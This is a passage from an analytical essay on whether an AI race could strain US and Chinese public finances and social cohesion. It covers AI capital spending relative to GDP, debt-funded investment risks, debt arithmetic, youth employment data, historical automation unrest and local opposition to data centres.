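It is less clear that military spending caused the Soviet collapse of 1991. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on its armed forces for decades, and the CIA found no great surge in Soviet spending in response to the American build-up under President Ronald Reagan. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's first economic reforms after the collapse, put more weight on the fall in oil prices in 1985 and 1986, which left the government short of money to import grain. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cut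 tax revenue, his government printed money to cover its deficits, and his political reforms gave the Soviet republics a chance to leave. North Korea's government has survived for decades while spending perhaps a fifth or more of the country's output on its armed forces.

Military spending most likely left the Soviet Union poorer and less able to cope with the shocks and policy mistakes of the late 1980s. A government would have to spend a very large share of its country's output on AI for many years to end up in a similar position.

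### AI spending in proportion

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. By October they planned to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *CBO projects soaring federal deficits and record debt, sounding fiscal alarm* (NJTODAY.NET, 2026) reports that investors and the Federal Reserve held about $32.3 trillion of federal debt in August. That debt roughly equals American GDP, so the four companies' planned investment is about 2.2 or 2.3 percent of GDP.

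The table compares this with the peak years of other large efforts. The American government figures come from a 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service.

| Effort | Share of the country's GDP | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | Government |
| Apollo Moon programme | 0.4% | Government |
| Four American technology companies, 2026 | 2.2–2.3% | Companies and their investors |
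| British railways, 1847 | About 7% | Private investors |
| Soviet armed forces, 1980s (CIA estimate) | 15–17% | Government |

The figure for AI is approximate. It includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, but leaves out other large investors. SpaceX, for example, plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

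AI investment is several times larger than the Apollo programme was as a share of the economy, but the US government pays for very little of it. About 1 percent of the US defence budget goes to AI, which is only a few hundredths of a percent of GDP. The Chinese government plays a larger role in its country's AI industry, but the latest phase of its chip fund, to be spent over several years, equals only about a quarter of a percent of one year's GDP.

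Britain's railway boom shows that a private investment boom can fail without ruining the government. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. During the panic of 1847 the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing banknotes, but taxpayers did not have to pay for the railways. The country also kept the track, which stayed useful for decades, whereas much of the money in AI goes on chips that will be out of date in a few years.

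American technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from profits, but they now have almost no surplus left. In the first nine months of 2026, four of them invested $497 billion and took in $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investment site. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45 billion short a year later.

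Large cloud companies are borrowing more as a result. They now account for 10 percent of the investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

### How private losses could reach a government

An investment boom funded by borrowing is more dangerous for a government than one funded by selling shares. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but when borrowers cannot repay, their lenders may fail too, and a government may feel it has to rescue those lenders. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought that an AI crash would not necessarily spread through the financial system, because most of the boom's funding had come from shares. A year later the IMF was much more worried about debt, according to Realtid's *IMF: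 Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*.

Some of the companies also depend on one another's money. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker records $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 such deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion in investment and $650 billion in loans, and promised $1.4 trillion in future business in return. If one of these AI companies could not keep its promises, its suppliers would lose expected sales and the value of their investments.

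Realtid describes a small example of how borrowing can spread losses. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had borrowed heavily to bet on AI. When its investments lost value in July 2026, its lenders demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell. Such sales can push prices down further and hurt other investors.

A crash would hurt public finances first through lost taxes. When the dot-com boom ended, American federal revenue fell from about 20 percent of GDP in 2000 to 16 percent in 2004, partly because of tax cuts and a recession. But federal debt held by the public rose only from about 34 to 36 percent of GDP. It doubled around the financial crisis of 2008, from 35 percent in 2007 to 70 percent in 2012. Rescuing banks and companies was a small part of this. The main rescue programme paid out about $440 billion and eventually lost around $31 billion. The government borrowed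 most of the money because the recession reduced tax revenue and increased spending.

U.S. federal debt is now about 100 percent of GDP. If an AI crash affected the debt as the dot-com crash did, that ratio would rise only slightly, but a repeat of 2008 would raise it to about 135 percent. Debt at that level would be a serious problem for the United States, though Japan's government has carried more relative to GDP for years.

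Rescues can be much more expensive for a small country. Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008 after a property boom, and spent about €64 billion rescuing them. Its public debt rose from 24 percent of GDP in 2007 to 120 percent in 2012, and it needed emergency loans from the European Union and the IMF. Ireland could not create its own currency, and its banks were very large relative to its economy.

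The IMF has tested how banks would cope with a downturn that combined an AI slowdown with trouble in the bond market. According to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, most banks could absorb the losses, but banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets would have weak capital reserves, up from 18 percent in the previous year's test. This makes a general banking collapse unlikely but not impossible. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt and rising interest rates leave governments much less room than in the past to support their economies after a shock.

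A government can also take on losses by promising to cover them. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centres. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. If the government guaranteed $500 billion in loans, borrowers defaulted on 40 percent, and lenders recovered half of that, taxpayers would lose $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. The United States could bear this easily, but a guarantee might encourage companies to borrow for worse projects.

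Talk of a race makes government rescues of AI companies more likely. A government that thinks national survival depends on leading in AI would find it hard to let a leading AI company fail, and companies that expect to be rescued can take larger risks. Governments already give up revenue through tax breaks for data centres. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned that governments could take on the costs of AI before they see the benefits, as Bove (2026) reports in *Before AI gains materialize*.

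A crash could also weaken the American position in the race without bankrupting the government. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American companies would respond by raising prices and seeking more defence contracts, which would shift some of their costs to taxpayers. Chinese companies could then win customers with cheaper models, especially in poorer countries. The article expected a crash partly because AI progress seemed to be levelling off in late 2025, and the advances of 2026 have weakened that argument. But companies can still lose money on technology that works well. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that the IMF thinks weaker profits or weaker investment could cause a crash.

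### Whether growth from AI could ease the debt

Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk has called the large-scale use of AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis". He has a point, because fast enough economic growth can reduce a country's debt burden even if it repays nothing.

Suppose debt is *d* percent of GDP, the average interest rate is *r* and the economy grows at rate *g*, including inflation. If the government's deficit before interest is *p* percent of GDP, next year's debt ratio is

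*d*(1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) + *p*.

The table shows how much the ratio would change in one year from 100 percent of GDP.

| Growth | Interest rate | Balanced budget before interest | Deficit before interest of 3% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | +2.0 points | +5.0 points |
| 4% | 4% | No change | +3.0 points |
| 6% | 4% | −1.9 points | +1.1 points |
| 6% | 5% | −0.9 points | +2.1 points |
| 7% | 4% | −2.8 points | +0.2 points |

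If a government's budget is balanced before interest and it pays 4 percent on its debt, growth of 4 percent holds the debt steady as a share of the economy, and growth of 6 percent cuts that share by about two points a year. But the American budget is far from balanced. Phillip Swagel, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), roughly estimates that with interest rates of 4 to 5 percent, the economy would have to grow by 7 to 8 percent a year to hold the debt steady, or 5 to 6 percent after inflation. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, compares this with growth of 2.2 percent in the second quarter. Bessent says 3 percent would be enough, while the estimate from a University of Pennsylvania model is 3.5 to 4 percent.

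Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which takes away some of the benefit. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from the CBO's forecast that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 30 years. It estimates that debt would reach about 136 percent instead if AI added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in most of the private economy. If interest rates did not rise with growth, debt would be another 12 points lower.

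About 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions for people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. But Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually let defence and many other programmes grow with the economy. If it did so again, part of the saving would disappear.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity from AI could cut the yearly US deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. But they think side effects could undo more than half of that reduction. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, and lost jobs would reduce tax revenue. More income might also go to company owners, whom the United States taxes more lightly than workers.

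An AI arms race could add more than $350 billion to American defence spending over ten years, according to Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. This is about 0.1 percent of GDP a year, a small addition to a defence budget of around 3 percent of GDP. Yale's Budget Lab finds that federal debt levels off only in its most optimistic case, where productivity rises strongly without mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

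A government also risks budgeting for growth from AI before it arrives. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises a paper by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, on the recent rise in American productivity. Luck attributes the rise to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic, and finds no sign that industries using more AI gained more. He estimates that if the government mistakes this one-off gain for a lasting one, it could borrow $2.2 trillion more than it expects over ten years.

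Debt would shrink quickly relative to GDP under the much faster growth that Aschenbrenner considers plausible. With growth of 30 percent, interest at 4 percent and a deficit before interest of 3 percent, it would fall from 100 to 83 percent of GDP in a year. Interest on new loans would probably be much higher than 4 percent in such a boom, but the interest on most existing government bonds is fixed, so a government that could tax the new income would have little trouble with its old debts.

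The danger is greater for a country that borrows heavily for the race and then falls behind. If China's economy boomed and America's did not, investors might move their money to China and demand higher interest from the US government. If American growth stayed at 4 percent and the deficit at 3 percent, but the average interest rate on federal debt rose from 4 to 6 percent, debt would grow by about five points of GDP a year instead of three.

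## Whether the race could fracture the societies that run it

An AI race could also damage a country from within by destroying jobs, putting power in few hands or turning voters against the technology. A divided country might struggle to use AI even if it had the best systems.

RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), by Michael Mazarr, argues that success in the AI era is mainly a social challenge. Mazarr expects many countries to have access to the technology, and the ones that prosper to be those that absorb its shocks and turn them to advantage. His framework comes from earlier RAND research on why great powers rise and fall. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, by Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, names seven qualities that successful countries tend to share: national ambition, a unified identity, shared opportunity, an active state, effective institutions, a habit of learning and adapting,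 and diversity and pluralism.

AI could strengthen or weaken each of these. In an interview with RAND (2026), Mazarr says DeepSeek's success made many Chinese people prouder of their country's science, which feeds national ambition. But people who let AI do their thinking, or expect it to take their jobs, may lose ambition. AI could help citizens win disputes with government offices, but it could also make it easier for those offices to ignore them.

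Like Ding, Mazarr cites Britain overtaking France in the Industrial Revolution, but he also stresses the 50 to 75 years Britain then spent on reforms to child labour, working conditions, the environment and politics. His other example is the Cold War, which he thinks the United States and its allies won because their societies were more open and adaptable.

These examples fit his argument, but the seven qualities are hard to test. Mazarr admits that a "learning and adapting society" is an abstract idea that people recognise when they see it, and they may recognise it more easily in a country they already know succeeded. Some of the qualities may also be results of success rather than causes, since a country that is growing richer has more opportunity to share. His point about time is more convincing. Britain had decades to work out its reforms, but he thinks countries have only a few years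 to start doing the same for AI. The United States would also start from a worse position than he would like, with low trust in government and a widespread feeling that ordinary people have lost control.

### Subtracting the costs

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, approaches the same problem through costs and benefits. Borrowing from earlier work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, he divides the AI race into five:

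- developing AGI
- adopting AI throughout the economy
- dominating the global market for AI systems
- using AI for military and intelligence purposes
- avoiding a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a disaster

Jackson thinks a country should aim for the largest net benefit, meaning AI's gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. He expects accidents to be common. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost American firms more than $5 billion. AI agents could spread errors at least as quickly. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five companies said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

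Jackson describes four futures, ranging from one where AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one where the reverse is true. In his illustration of the middle two, a country that gets advanced AI late has costs 5 percent lower than the winner's. The table adds invented figures for each country's gain from AI, 100 a year before costs, and for the runner-up's delay, five years.

| Jackson's scenario | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's |
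|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant net benefit | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| 2. Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 16 years |
| 3. Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| 4. Significant net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

In the second scenario, the winner has accumulated 50 by the time the runner-up starts. The runner-up then gains 4.5 more each year than the winner, so it catches up about 11 years later. If the winner's accidents also reduce the runner-up's total by 10 a year while it waits, catching up takes 22 years.

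A 5 percent saving on costs matters this much only when costs are nearly as large as benefits. In the first scenario, being better at preventing accidents adds almost nothing compared with a five-year head start. Jackson also sets aside the possibility that rivals try to deny the winner its gains. In his illustration, the runner-up has time to catch up, which a winner with a decisive advantage might not allow.

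His scenarios also leave out who gains and who loses, which is crucial to whether a society holds together. If a fifth of the population gains a total of 100 from AI and everyone else loses a total of 60, the country is 40 better off overall, but four in five people are worse off and can vote.

### Young workers and the evidence on jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from the "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study of American payroll records. Its latest update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent below what it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

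The 19 percent figure is the decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others, so roughly half the gap comes from growth elsewhere rather than lost jobs. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the declines are largest where AI does tasks for people instead of helping people do them.

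Unemployment among recent graduates has not risen nearly as dramatically. It was 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), about the same as a year earlier and below the roughly 7 percent it reached after the 2008 financial crisis. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI, so something other than AI is probably weakening the job market.

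Remote work may be one reason for the fall in hiring of junior staff, because it makes beginners harder to train. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that this hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that jobs consisting mostly of carrying out tasks were already doing worse than others before the pandemic.

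Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they account for remote work and interest rates or leave out technology companies. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

Both sets of figures could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which widens the employment gap without raising unemployment. According to the New York Fed, 42 percent of recent graduates work in jobs that do not usually require a degree. AI may therefore be closing some careers to young people without yet causing mass unemployment. That could leave many educated people feeling cheated, but it is far from a social breakdown.

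### What automation did to politics in the past

British textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines in 1811. The government sent about 12,000 troops against them, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830, farm workers in southern England destroyed threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in a 2020 study that places with more threshing machines had more riots. They used differences in soil, which affected how useful the machines were, to show that the machines helped to cause the unrest. Rioting was less common where people could find other work.

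The unrest had an economic basis. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent. Industrialisation eventually made workers much better off, but many people who lived through its first decades died before that happened.

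Industrial robots have had smaller but measurable effects. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4 percent. In a place with 100,000 adults, that is about 200 fewer people with jobs.

Even losses on this scale may affect elections. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that Donald Trump gained more support in parts of the United States with more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the 2016 election. But fewer than 80,000 votes decided those three states, so almost anything that moved votes could have changed the result. A more informative study of 13 western European countries, by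 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

Since 1830, losses from automation have led to protest votes more often than to armed revolt. AI could have a different effect because it threatens office workers and graduates, who tend to vote more and know more about organising than the farm workers of 1830 did. They also have more savings and a better chance of finding other work.

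### Power and income in few hands

Segal considers the overwhelming influence of private companies a defining feature of the AI age. If AI replaced most workers, the companies that owned the data centres could receive much of the income now paid as wages. A government that controlled those companies, or took most of its revenue from them, would have less reason to care about everyone else.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this comparison with oil states in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. A government that depends on taxes from workers needs them to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay, while one that depends on oil can neglect most of its people and use the revenue to pay soldiers and reward supporters. In the United States, about 85 percent of federal revenue now comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. Drago and Laine fear that if AI companies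 provided most of it instead, governments would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary citizens.

Scholars disagree about how much oil itself is to blame. The political scientist Michael Ross calculated in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other countries to have authoritarian rulers and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. The United States and other democracies would face AI with institutions closer to Norway's than to those of most oil states.

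The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because AI could replace soldiers and oil cannot. The coup that Soviet officials attempted against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader with obedient AI systems would depend much less on people who might refuse an order. No government is close to this yet, and getting there would require robots or autonomous weapons as well as software. But a race gives governments reasons to build these systems quickly and secretly.

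### Opposition to data centres

Most Americans will first encounter the AI race through data centres and their own electricity bills. Residents object to data centres because the buildings use a lot of power and water and employ few people once built. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator with about 60 percent of the vote, after a campaign about rising power bills in which data centres were an issue. By 2026, nearly three-quarters of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll did not want a data centre nearby.

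A few people have turned to violence. Jackson cites reports from April 2026 that someone apparently opposed to data centres shot at an Indianapolis city councillor's home. The reports also describe two violent incidents at or near Sam Altman's home, although it was unclear whether both targeted him.

So far, opposition to data centres is much closer to ordinary politics than to social fracture. Opponents include both Republicans and Democrats, so the issue does not simply deepen the existing division between the parties. They can also win peacefully, through planning boards and elections. The risk of fracture would increase if Washington overrode local decisions in the name of national security, because residents would have less to gain from attending meetings or voting.

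Local opposition could still take away some of the United States' advantage in compute, without any action by China, if it delays enough data centres.

### What racing adds

Companies would use AI to save labour even if China had no AI, so a race between countries cannot explain all these harms. Abraham and colleagues distinguish the risks of advanced technology itself from the risks created by incentives to rush it. In their model, a country accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk.

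Speed can turn a manageable change into a crisis. Suppose AI eliminates occupations that employ 20 percent of workers, and 2.5 percent of the workers in every occupation retire each year. Retirements from those occupations then equal 0.5 percent of the whole workforce a year.

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Jobs lost each year (share of all workers) | Covered by retirement | Workers who must find other work each year |
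|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.5% | 0.5% | None |
| 10 years | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 years | 4% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

If the change takes 40 years, nobody has to lose a job, although young people have to choose other careers. If it takes five years, more than one worker in six has to find other work. New jobs may also arrive too late to help, because some would come from firms that do not exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, and traces how successive groups of new firms added to American employment after 1978.

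It is unclear how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry between countries rather than between companies. The effect of national rivalry on regulation is easier to see. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the grounds that the United States was in a race with its adversaries. In July, however, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Rules on dismissals or electricity prices would do little to slow AI research, so weakening them would add to social strain and do little for the American lead.

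### Whether growth and good policy can hold a society together

Optimists about AI reply that it will make countries rich enough to look after those who lose. Suppose, for example, that a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages, and AI raises its output to 110 while putting a tenth of workers out of a job. Those workers lose 6 and everyone else gains 16. If the government could tax the gains, it could replace all the lost wages and still leave everyone else 10 better off.

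The calculation is less reassuring if AI displaces workers without raising output much. If output stays at 100, those who keep their jobs or own the machines gain 6, and replacing the lost wages would take all of that gain. Acemoglu expects much smaller productivity gains from AI than Erik Brynjolfsson does, according to Fortune (2026). Gains may also go abroad. The National (2026) argues that the countries that own the chips, models and data centres will take most of the new wealth. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI needs, and its presidential policy chief has suggested paying citizens an "AI dividend" from the profits. A country that only buys AI would have much less to share.

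Societies have survived large changes in work. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, while the country expanded secondary education and created public pensions and unemployment insurance. But that shift took a century, and the country went through the Great Depression during it.

Germany's experience with robots is more recent and fairly encouraging. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs offset the losses. Many existing workers kept their jobs by learning new tasks, and most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the workforce. The American payroll records show a similar pattern for AI. Protecting people who already have jobs can therefore prevent conflict at work while leaving young people worse off.

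RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* summarises Mazarr's recommendations, which include teaching people about AI at every level of education, using it to improve government, and supporting uses that widen opportunity. He expects reform to come mostly from states, charities, companies and citizens rather than from Washington. That may be right for schools, which can try different methods and compare them. It is less convincing for mass unemployment or the concentration of wealth, because charities have no power to tax AI companies. Jackson suggests treating help for displaced workers as part of a country's strategy for winning the race. This might appeal to officials who would otherwise dismiss the same programmes as welfare.

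### Whether China is more exposed

The Chinese public is much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2025 survey by University of Melbourne researchers, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Chinese officials also don't have to worry about losing the next election if they approve a data centre.

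AI has already helped the Chinese government control protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition systems for the police after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. A Chinese government facing angry unemployed workers would therefore have better tools for containing them than an American government would be allowed to use.

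But China may have more trouble with job losses themselves. In August 2025, before AI had spread far through the economy, its official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18.9 percent. Unemployment insurance covers only about a third of its workers. China survived the loss of tens of millions of jobs in state-owned companies around the year 2000, despite large protests in some industrial cities, but its economy was then growing by 8 to 10 percent a year and new private firms were hiring. Growth is now about half as fast, and the "AI Plus" targets push companies to adopt AI quickly.

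China's leaders also have a harder time learning that a policy is failing, because censorship hides complaints from them as well as from the public. In November 2022, after almost three years of little open opposition, protests against pandemic restrictions broke out in several cities, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The government can reverse course quickly when it feels threatened, but by then a policy pursued in the name of a race could have put many people out of work.
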